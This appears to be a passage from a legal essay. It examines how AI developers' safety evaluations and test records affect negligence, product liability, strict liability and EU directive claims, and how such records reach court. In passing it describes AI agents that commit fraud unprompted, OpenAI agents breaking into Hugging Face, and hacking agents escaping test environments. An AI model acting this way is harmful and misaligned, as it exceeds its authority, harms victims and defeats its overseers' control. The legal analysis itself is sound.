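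Opacity is a bigger problem for the phishing victims than for the chatbot user. The user needs to know only how often the chatbot gave bad advice and whether developers know how to correct it, not why it gave that advice. Her expert can establish both from the chatbot's outputs. The phishing agent may misbehave only in long tasks that are expensive to reproduce, and there may be no known way to train the behaviour out of it. Weil's argument is most convincing when the missing test would have revealed a danger that nobody knew how to fix.

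Ramakrishnan replies that courts do not insist on strict proof in such cases. When the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims, judges have often relaxed them. They can do this because a jury usually decides breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for thin evidence of causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could say whether a search would have found him alive, but a federal appeals court still ordered the shipowner to pay full damages.

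Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would help as much as Weil hopes. The plaintiff would no longer have to prove what better testing would have achieved, but would still have to prove that the model caused the injury. Judges might even dismiss more cases for lack of that proof if they could no longer consider the developer's carelessness, though Ramakrishnan calls this speculative.

The reply is persuasive as a description of what judges tend to do. Whether it helps a particular plaintiff depends on the doctrine, and some of the doctrines Ramakrishnan cites fit AI better than others.

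### Warnings that nobody gave

A defendant can easily claim that the victim would have ignored a warning, and this is hard to disprove, especially if the victim has died. The California Supreme Court made this point in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), where a father and his five-year-old son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required sign warning that there was none.

Judges developed the "heeding presumption" to deal with this problem. It lets the plaintiff reach the jury without strong evidence that she would have followed an adequate warning. The chatbot user could use it if she claims the chatbot should have told her to check the ingredients of both medicines. The developer might answer that people routinely click past such messages, and its records of how users respond to warnings could support this.

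The presumption that a warning would have been heeded does not help the dairy whose computers were destroyed by a criminal's worm. The dairy never used the model, and the criminal would almost certainly not have heeded a warning against committing crimes.

A court could extend the idea from the user to the developer by presuming that a company would have acted on a bad test result. This seems fair, since a company that pays for safety tests presumably means to act on the results. The presumption would help the plaintiff with the second step of the chatbot case, but the plaintiff would still have to prove the other two.

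### The overdose

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is the case that helps plaintiffs most, and Abraham (2013) calls it the most "provocative" of its kind. In 1989, a naval hospital's pharmacy in Connecticut gave Patricia Zuchowicz a prescription for 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the maximum recommended dose. She took that dose for a month, then 800 milligrams a day for about two more months. That autumn, doctors diagnosed her with a rare and fatal lung disease, and she died in 1991. The government admitted that the prescription was negligent but denied that it had caused the disease.

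Her husband had to prove that the disease was caused by the drug, and specifically by the overdose, since a normal dose might have had the same effect. There were no formal studies of such high doses. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. If a car without lights is in a collision at night, for example, its driver might show that the street was brightly lit.

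The chatbot user could argue that skipping safety tests is careless because it makes dangerous advice more likely to reach users, and that such advice then reached her. The developer could rebut this by running the cancelled test and finding nothing. If it chose not to, the jury might wonder why.

Two features of *Zuchowicz* limit its use in AI cases. First, an overdose acts on the body directly, whereas a missing test does harm only through the decisions it would have changed, so a judge might see a weaker link between the carelessness and the injury. Second, Calabresi applied the rule only to whether the overdose was to blame, not to whether the drug was. To prove that the drug was to blame, the husband relied on a lung specialist who had ruled out the other known drug-related causes. The specialist also testified that the timing suggested an overdose, so the husband's case did not depend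 on the rule alone. Under *Zuchowicz*, the dairy would still have to prove that the criminal used the model at all, which is its equivalent of proving that the drug was to blame.

### Evidence that the defendant's carelessness destroyed

*Haft* may be a better fit for untested models. A father and son drowned at a hotel that had no lifeguard, and no one saw it happen. A lifeguard would have been there to save them and would also have been a witness, so the hotel's negligence deprived the family of both protection and evidence of what happened. The court shifted the burden to the hotel to prove that a lifeguard would have made no difference.

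A capability evaluation likewise protects people by revealing a danger before release and leaves a record of what the model could do. A developer that skipped the test and has since deleted the model is in much the same position as the hotel. The comparison does not hold if the developer kept the model, because both sides can still find out what the test would have shown.

The family in *Haft* also had more than an absence of evidence. The known facts strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have saved the swimmers, and a statute required the hotel to take precautions. A plaintiff who can say only that some test might have found something would be asking a court to extend *Haft* considerably.

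### Market-share liability

In other cases the plaintiff cannot identify the company responsible. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and by the time the harm appeared nobody could tell whose product her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Mosk (1980) held for a bare majority of the California Supreme Court that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took. The dissent objected that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not to have played no part.

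Dividing liability by market share works for DES because every company made the drug to an identical formula, so a company's market share is a reasonable estimate of the chance that its product caused the injury. AI models differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. A company with 40% of chatbot users might account for almost none of the malware made with chatbots if criminals prefer a less popular model with weaker safeguards.

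The closest match to DES is a single downloadable model that many companies host for the public. If a criminal used one of the identical copies and nobody could tell which, a court might divide the damages among the hosts. But the dairy would know who developed the model, so it would not need *Sindell* to sue the developer. *Sindell* also does not help anyone prove that better testing would have prevented an injury.

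### Whether the criminal used this model

If the criminal used a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have a log of the prompts and answers. An expert can compare the code in those answers with the code in the worm, and the dates of the conversations with the date of the attack. The log can also help the developer if the model refused or the criminal only asked it to tidy up a finished program.

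A downloaded model runs on the criminal's own computer and sends no usage records to anyone. Unless the police seize that computer, the dairy may never learn which model wrote the worm, or whether any model did. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release their models for download, which is the riskier form of release.

Even when a company hosts the model, a victim may be unable to prove how a criminal used it. Criminals open accounts under false names or spread the work over several companies' models, and a company may not keep its logs for long. It may also have switched off logging, as Anthropic did for the contractors who had access to Claude without bioweapon filters. A victim of one of those contractors could cite *Haft* to argue that the company should bear the burden of proof, because its decision not to keep logs left the victim without evidence.

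A log may identify an account but not the person who used it, and a claim can fail if the attacker is unidentified. In 1996, three men beat Marianne Saelzler and tried to rape her while she was delivering a package to a 300-unit apartment complex. The owners had received 41 reports of trespass and 45 of broken gates and fences in the previous year. A security expert said that daytime guards and working gates would have prevented the attack. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400*, Justice Chin (2001) wrote for a 4–3 majority that the claim failed because nobody had caught the attackers and they might have been tenants with keys. The majority reversed an appeals court decision that had put the burden of proof on the owners.

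*Saelzler* is probably the developer's best precedent in California. Even if the dairy proves from logs that the worm came from the developer's model, the developer can argue that this unknown criminal might have got past stronger safeguards too. The dairy can partly answer this because a chat log, unlike an apartment corridor, records what the attacker tried. If the criminal asked for a worm and got one, a basic filter would probably have been enough to stop him. If he spent three weeks working around refusals, the developer's argument is much stronger.

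### Whether the model added anything

The criminal might have been able to write the worm without the model. Lawsuits against gun makers run into a similar difficulty. Goldberg and Zipursky's *Concern for Cause* discusses an article in which the law professors Twerski and Sebok analyze the few cases that had gone forward. On their analysis, any negligence by the gun makers seemed to have raised the risk to the public only slightly, which would make it hard to show that the negligence caused a particular shooting.

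Uplift trials are the most direct evidence on this question, because the people working without the model show how an attacker would have done without it. In Anthropic's 2025 trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon, the group with only the internet scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Suppose, for illustration, that these scores were chances of success. Of every 63 people who succeeded with the model, 25 would have succeeded anyway and 38 would not. The chance that any one of them succeeded because of the model would then be about 60%, which is enough for a plaintiff.

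A claim passes the ordinary test only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chances. Simons's *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* describes a doctor whose late diagnosis raises a patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%. The delay accounts for only a third of the deaths, so a claim that it killed the patient fails. A claim involving Claude Sonnet 4 would also fail, because its group scored 42% and the model accounts for only 17 of those 42 points, or about 40%.

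| | Without | With | Share due to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed diagnosis (Simons) | 30% | 45% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 60% |

Anthropic set its threshold for stricter safeguards at an uplift of 2.8 times, well above a doubling, so a model can stay below the threshold and still be the probable cause of a particular attack. Opus 4's score has a margin of error of 13 points, so the true figure could be as low as 50%, exactly double the internet group's score. A doubling would show only an even chance that the model caused the attack, which is not enough for a plaintiff to win.

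No court should take the 60% at face value. The participants only wrote plans, so the study did not show that anyone would have succeeded, and its averages may not describe an attacker who already has years of experience. Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards for the study. The dairy would need a study about hacking, and if its complaint was that the safeguards were too weak, that study would have to compare the model as released with the same model under the protections that careful testing would have led to.

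The choice of control group may matter most. Anthropic's control group had internet access, but a criminal who can't use one company's model can often use another's. If a rival model would have given him a 60% chance of success and the defendant's model gave him 63%, the extra three points account for only about 5% of successful attacks. Every developer could make this argument by citing the others' models, and the dairy would then recover nothing from any of them.

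In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit a third man in the eye. California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. But both hunters had fired toward the victim, whereas a rival developer whose model the criminal never used has done nothing to the dairy. To help the dairy, a court would have to hold the first developer liable even though the criminal could have used the rival's model instead, and *Summers* does not go that far.

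## Test results in product liability and strict liability

The chatbot user with the damaged liver had to prove what three more weeks of testing would have achieved, because she claimed that the testing was careless. If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, she can bring a product liability claim instead. She then has to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her, but she often doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer's tests still matter, mainly as evidence of what the chatbot was like.

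### Whether an AI model is a product

The best-known American ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service rather than a product. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only which claims could continue.

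Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products. One appeals court had refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons literature. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

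Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said to her son about sex and suicide and to the app's design. The app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The harmful conversations did not defeat the claims, because on Garcia's account the design defects had made them possible.

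The distinction between a product and the ideas it conveys is hard to apply to language models, because their output is mostly words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because it concerned the ideas in the book. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them much like a compass. A developer would compare its chatbot's medical advice to the encyclopaedia. The user would have a stronger claim about something the developer built or left out, such as a filter that checks answers about medicines. Tests of safeguards are therefore more relevant to a product claim than tests of what a model knows.

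No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. In July 2025, she refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. The court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' lawsuits.

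Other defendants still contest the point. OpenAI's filings in a group of California cases call ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review expects that description to decide the product liability claims if the court accepts it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families bringing those cases were still litigating in a San Francisco court in December 2026. In another case, Google has argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). *Garcia* is a useful precedent for plaintiffs, but it is a single trial judge's ruling on Florida law and does not bind the California courts.

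The dairy whose computers the worm destroyed could bring a product claim even though it never used the model. Florida, for example, extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. A claim would be harder to bring if the company used the model only internally. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment as one of several limits on the doctrine's scope, along with the storage of model weights, open-source release and private access. Internal test results, however alarming, do not make an unreleased model a product.

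### Design defects

A plaintiff has to identify what was wrong with the design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) cites litigation against Meta in which the alleged defects included infinite scroll and the timing of notifications, both of which engineers could have designed differently. The article suggests that the equivalent defect in a chatbot could be the absence of "refusal architecture", a design that makes the chatbot decline certain requests.

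California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family in *Raine*, one of the suits against OpenAI, argues that ChatGPT fails this test.

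Under the consumer expectations test, liability does not depend on whether the developer knew of the problem, so a clean evaluation is not a defence in itself. An evaluation can show how often the product falls short of consumers' expectations, but it does not establish what those expectations are, since few consumers read system cards. California courts later limited the test to products about which ordinary experience gives people definite expectations. Most people would expect a chatbot not to approve a double dose of a painkiller, but they may have no idea how well it should resist a jailbreak.

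The test makes little sense in the dairy's case because the consumer was the criminal, who got the worm he asked for. Ramakrishnan counts this "special focus on consumer interests" among the ways product liability distorts the issues.

California's other test compares a design's risks with its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A developer that ran few tests has little evidence of this. In many other states, the plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design.

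Suppose that the chatbot answers a million questions a year about combining medicines and gives dangerous advice in one of every 500. If 1% of those 2,000 dangerous answers lead to an injury costing $100,000, the annual harm is $2 million. The developer has tested a filter that catches 90% of the dangerous answers, which would prevent $1.8 million of harm. The filter costs $300,000 a year and blocks 40,000 harmless answers worth $5 each to users, for a total cost of $500,000. On these invented figures, the design without the filter is defective. The plaintiff's expert could take the error rate, the catch rate and the number of harmless answers blocked from the developer's tests.

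Developers collect such figures. For instance, when SecureBio checked GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards, it measured how often the model refused dangerous requests and how often it answered harmless ones.

A developer's files may also contain the alternative design itself, because developers compare many versions of a model before choosing one to release. The most damaging record would show that the company rejected a safer version that performed nearly as well. A later model is weaker evidence, because the plaintiff must show that its protections were feasible earlier. Astra refused far more cyberattack jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone injured through Sol would have to show that OpenAI could have given it similar protections when Sol was released. A plaintiff can more easily rely on safeguards that the company already uses elsewhere. Anthropic could hardly argue that the blocks in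 Claude Fable 5 were technically impossible in Claude Mythos 5, though it could argue that its vetted partners needed to do the blocked work.

The alternative design has to be safer overall. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines would not have told the user to take the cold remedy, but it would also fail to warn another user that she had already taken too much. Retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others, so a plaintiff's expert would need to test the alternative well beyond the kind of question that led to the injury.

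Some dangerous decisions concern a company's procedures rather than its product's design. Ramakrishnan criticises product liability for separating products from procedures. Anthropic's contractors, for example, had access to Claude without its bioweapon filters because of a decision about who could use which settings. A court can examine that decision directly in a negligence claim, but in a product liability claim the plaintiff would have to recast it as a flaw in Claude.

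### Failure to warn

Failure-to-warn claims depend more on knowledge. Two asbestos cases show how far courts have differed on whether a manufacturer can be liable for not warning of a danger nobody knew about.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), manufacturers argued that they could not have warned workers because medical science had not yet discovered the danger. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence. It reasoned that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, and that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also expected liability for undiscovered dangers to encourage more safety research, since the state of scientific knowledge depends partly on how much manufacturers have spent on such research. Finally, the court worried that a jury would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

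California took the opposite position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). Carl Anderson had worked around asbestos insulation as an electrician in a naval shipyard. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge generally recognised at the time. The court thought manufacturers would otherwise become the insurers of everyone who used their products.

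The rule in *Anderson* is still stricter than negligence, as the court illustrated with an example about testing. A manufacturer whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably trust its own results and give no warning. It may then escape liability in negligence, but not under strict liability, because the danger was known to science.

The table compares the three rules for an AI developer that gave no warning, assuming that a warning would have prevented the injury.

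| State of the evidence at release | Negligence | *Anderson* | *Beshada* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests found the danger | Liable if a reasonable developer would have warned | Liable | Liable |
| The developer's tests found nothing, but other researchers had established the danger | Not liable if it reasonably trusted its own tests | Liable | Liable |
| No test available at the time would have found the danger | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

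Two years after *Beshada*, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court limited that decision to its circumstances and allowed a drug company to argue that nobody could have known of the danger. But it made the company prove this, since the company was in the best position to know what research existed. Most American courts now impose liability only if the danger was at least knowable.

For AI, the hard cases under *Anderson* involve dangers that only one laboratory has found. If a developer finds in unpublished tests that its chatbot makes some users delusional, it knows of the danger and has to warn. A rival with a similar chatbot can argue that an unpublished result is not generally recognised knowledge. Once the first developer describes the result in a system card, the rival loses that argument, whether or not its staff read the card.

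A warning must also reach someone who can use it. A system card that reports a 1-in-500 error rate is of little use to a person asking about cold remedies. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown that she habitually read warnings or restricted his use of technology, but Conway found no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead such a history. The app stores listed Character A.I. as suitable for children of 12 until several months after Sewell's death.

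The allegations in that case also show how an internal safety review can become evidence that a company knew of a risk. Garcia alleged that the founders had earlier asked Google to release a chatbot they built there, and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Conway cited the alleged warning, among other allegations, when she ruled that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. At that stage, Conway did not decide whether the allegations were true.

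### Malfunctions

A plaintiff can sometimes win a product case without any test record or expert account of the design. In *Welge v. Planters Lifesavers* (1994), a jar of peanuts shattered when a man put the lid back on, badly injuring his hand. He could not say what was wrong with the glass, but a federal appeals court let his claim continue because a jar does not normally shatter in ordinary use unless it is defective.

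Under the malfunction doctrine, the plaintiff has to show that the accident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a defect, and that a defect present when the product was sold was at least part of the cause. If a court accepts that an AI agent is a product, the doctrine could help the phishing victims in Weil's example, whose identities an agent stole after a user told it to start a business. An agent that commits fraud without being told to has plainly malfunctioned, even if nobody can explain why.

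Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring a similar doctrine into negligence. A plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The doctrine would cover models that are not products, including those a company uses internally. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a strong candidate for it, because a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have committed a crime.

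A malfunction is better evidence of a flaw than of carelessness, which is a problem for this proposal. A bottling company that takes proper care rarely sells a jar that shatters, but even careful developers release models that sometimes misbehave, because nobody knows how to prevent it completely. The proposal therefore needs another justification, and the best one seems to be that the developer has the evidence. A developer has more reason to explain itself if it faces a jury than if it can end the case before trial. To show a jury that it took care, it could produce records of its evaluations, its safeguards and its response to bad results, which a plaintiff would ordinarily need to prove carelessness.

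The doctrine would do little to help victims of deliberate misuse. The model followed its instructions when it wrote the worm the criminal asked for. The dairy could call this a malfunction if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests. But if a filter is known to stop only nine attacks in ten, it is hard to call its failure to stop the tenth unexpected.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

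Some activities carry strict liability whether or not a product is involved. The usual example is blasting: a company that uses dynamite must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every precaution. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

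Strict liability can reverse the effect of a test result. Suppose a developer adds every safeguard it knows of to a hacking agent, and the agent still escapes from its test environment in one of every 200 runs. In a negligence case, the developer could use this record to show that it did everything a reasonable company could do. In a strict liability case, the plaintiff could use the same record to show that reasonable care does not remove the danger. The plaintiff can bring both claims at once. If the developer answers the strict liability claim by saying that better containment would have stopped the agent, the jury will want to know why the developer did not use it.

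Evidence that ordinary care would control the risk weighs against strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago-area rail yard. Judge Richard Posner declined to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it, because careful maintenance and inspection could prevent such leaks. A developer could cite the case if its tests show that a known safeguard reduces the risk to a low level.

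Weil wants courts to treat training and releasing the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to reduce dangers that a court could not identify, and to hold back a model whose remaining risks exceed its value. Weil would add punitive damages where a modest accident shows that the developer had risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Capability evaluations would be important evidence for setting the amount of those damages, since they help show how much worse the accident could have been.

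One obstacle to strict liability is that it does not apply to activities in common usage. Driving is dangerous, but it does not carry strict liability because so many people do it, and chatbots are now commonplace too. Weil's supporters can reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models, just as few people use dynamite. The *Restatement*'s commentary gives some support to the common-usage objection. It treats supplying electricity as common usage, although few companies do it, because power lines run through every community.

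Misuse by others is another problem, because the definition covers only the danger that remains when *everybody* takes reasonable care, and the criminal who wrote the worm did not. Similarly, courts have declined to treat the sale of handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. The doctrine therefore suits accidents in which the model acts on its own better than it suits the dairy's case.

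Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people $500 million in benefits, and cause $200 million in damage that no precaution can prevent. Society would gain $400 million from its release. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $100 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, the jury can count the benefits to everyone.

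If the benefits to other people are only $50 million, the release would instead leave society $50 million worse off. Strict liability would stop it without anyone having to estimate those benefits, while negligence would stop it only if the developer expected a jury to weigh the benefits and harms correctly. A government could also subsidise useful models directly instead of leaving their victims to bear the losses. Which rule works better depends on how large the outside benefits are and how well juries can judge them. Capability evaluations help less with this because they measure dangers much better than benefits.

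Courts seem unlikely to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to chatbots in general. They might be more willing to apply it to a narrow activity, such as running hacking agents that have already escaped from a test environment. It would also cover internal use, which product liability largely does not. But the victim would still need to have suffered physical harm, and an agent that breaks into a system and only copies files may not have caused any.

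### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products, presumably including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. That directive does not say whether software is a product.

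The new directive compensates only natural persons. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and it covers destroyed or corrupted data only if they are not used for professional purposes. The dairy could not recover for its control computers under the directive and would need to rely on other national law. The chatbot user could claim for the injury to her liver. The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so it could apply to chatbot cases in which a user survives with a psychiatric illness.

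Internal use is more likely to fall within the directive than within American product liability. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and a product enters service when somebody first uses it commercially in the EU without having put it on the market. On their face, these definitions cover a model that a company runs only for its own staff in Paris, though probably not one that it runs only in San Francisco. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its development or supply is non-commercial, so a company that gives away model weights as part of its business may still be liable.

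Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A later, better product does not by itself make an earlier one defective, so Astra's improved refusal rate alone would not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was defective.

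Under Article 9, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The chatbot user could probably meet this standard with her conversation and her medical records. She could then ask for the developer's tests of medical advice, but probably not its hacking evaluations, because disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also order a developer that hands over millions of lines of test logs to present them in an understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. Many European courts have traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's files, so this article could make a large practical difference, though American discovery is generally broader.

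Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it provides several presumptions that the developer can rebut. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances

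Withholding a bad evaluation may therefore harm a developer more than disclosing it would. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A developer that never tested its chatbot on medicines has no results to withhold, so the first presumption does not seem to apply to it, though it would have less evidence to rebut the other two.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typically consistent with it. If a chatbot is defective because it approves double doses of paracetamol, liver damage is consistent with that defect. A claimant with liver damage would not have to prove what further testing would have found, whether the developer would have acted, or whether its fix would have worked.

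If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume either or both if she shows they are likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

The developer can use its own evaluations in rebuttal, but they need to be large enough to catch rare failures. A chatbot that gives bad advice once in every 500 conversations has about a 14% chance of completing a 1,000-conversation test without a mistake. With 1,500 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. A clean result also proves little if the test questions were much easier than real users' questions.

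Under Article 11, a developer has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the older version of this defence as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's adviser in that case described research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find.

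A developer's own negative test therefore only weakly supports the defence. The developer would need to show that the best available elicitation methods would also have missed the problem, perhaps using reports from outside evaluators who had tried them. If another laboratory had published a test that reveals the defect, the defence would probably fail. An unpublished result might not defeat it, because nobody outside that laboratory had access to the result.

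The defence depends on the state of knowledge when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps that control, so a claimant will argue that the developer must take account of tests published after release. The developer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the defect came from its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

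A directive does not itself give an injured person a claim against a private company. Each member state must first put it into national law, and the deadline is 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to help someone injured by software.

National laws on undiscoverable defects can differ even after every state has implemented the directive. Under Article 18, states may keep existing rules that deny developers the Article 11 defence, if they notify the European Commission by the same deadline. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of products, if the rules are proportionate and justified by the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the old directive. Where a state excludes the defence, its law comes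 close to *Beshada*, and a developer is liable even if it proves that no existing test would have found the defect.

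## How test records are obtained, admitted and used in court

Suppose that a month before the release, one of the developer's engineers wrote a report on the model's hacking tests. With its safeguards switched off, the model had produced a working worm in 6 of 20 attempts. The engineer recommended a stronger filter, and the company released the model without one. The dairy's lawyers would want this report, but they do not know it exists. A court in the European Union could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim was plausible. In the United States, the dairy's lawyers can demand relevant evidence themselves, and the judge usually gets involved only if the developer objects.

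### Discovery

Discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, often fully begins after the court refuses to dismiss the claim. Under the federal rules, each side can demand any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. The material does not have to be admissible at trial. Most states have similar rules.

The dairy would ask for the hacking evaluations of this model and its predecessors, drafts of the reports, transcripts of the test runs, and messages in which staff discussed the results. It probably could not get the virology tests, because they have nothing to do with computer worms. The dairy could also make the developer choose a representative to answer questions about its testing under oath, which would help because outsiders rarely know what a company calls its tests or where it keeps them.

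In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in the copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that disclosure would invade its users' privacy. A single lawsuit over a worm would need far fewer records, so the AI developer would have more trouble arguing that the burden was too great.

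Judges usually deal with secrecy through a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it. A transcript that contains a working computer worm is dangerous as well as commercially sensitive, so a judge might let only the dairy's outside lawyers and experts read it, on a machine with no internet connection. Because judges can issue these orders, a developer can rarely withhold a report altogether just because it is secret. An order offers less protection at trial, since trials are generally public, and a developer may settle to avoid having its test results read out in open court.

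### The duty to keep records

A company has to keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. OpenAI had obvious reason to expect one when it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the dairy's case, the duty might start only when somebody tells the developer that its model may have written the worm. By then the developer may have retired the model and deleted the logs on its usual schedule, which it is normally free to do.

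The dairy's lawyers should therefore write to the developer early and name what they need, including the exact model version, the standing instructions the company gave the model, the filter settings, the conversation logs and the test transcripts. Without these, an expert cannot easily check what the figure of 6 out of 20 meant.

If the developer loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced, a federal judge can order whatever is needed to cure the resulting harm to the dairy. For example, the judge might let the dairy tell the jury about the loss. The harshest penalties require a finding that the developer intended to deprive the dairy of the evidence. They include telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the developer, and deciding the case against it without a trial.

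Judges can also suspend routine deletion. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. Such an order can preserve only what a company has recorded, so it would not help where logging was off, as it was for Anthropic's contractors.

### Privilege and the company's lawyers

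Privilege is the developer's best chance of withholding the report. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers that are made to get legal advice. If the engineer had written to the company's lawyer to ask whether the worm result created a legal duty to delay the release, the dairy could not obtain that message. But the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts. The dairy could still question the engineer under oath about how often the model had written a worm.

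Sending a copy of a test report to a lawyer does not make the report privileged. Federal courts in California and other western states ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of the communication. The primary purpose of a pre-release test is normally to decide whether and how to release the model.

A separate rule protects work product, meaning material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The other side can still get factual work product if it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere. Lawyers' opinions and strategy have much stronger protection.

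The 2020 ruling in the Capital One data breach litigation shows how difficult it is to turn ordinary safety work into work product. Before a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank, Capital One already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, but at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, and the bank later gave it to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

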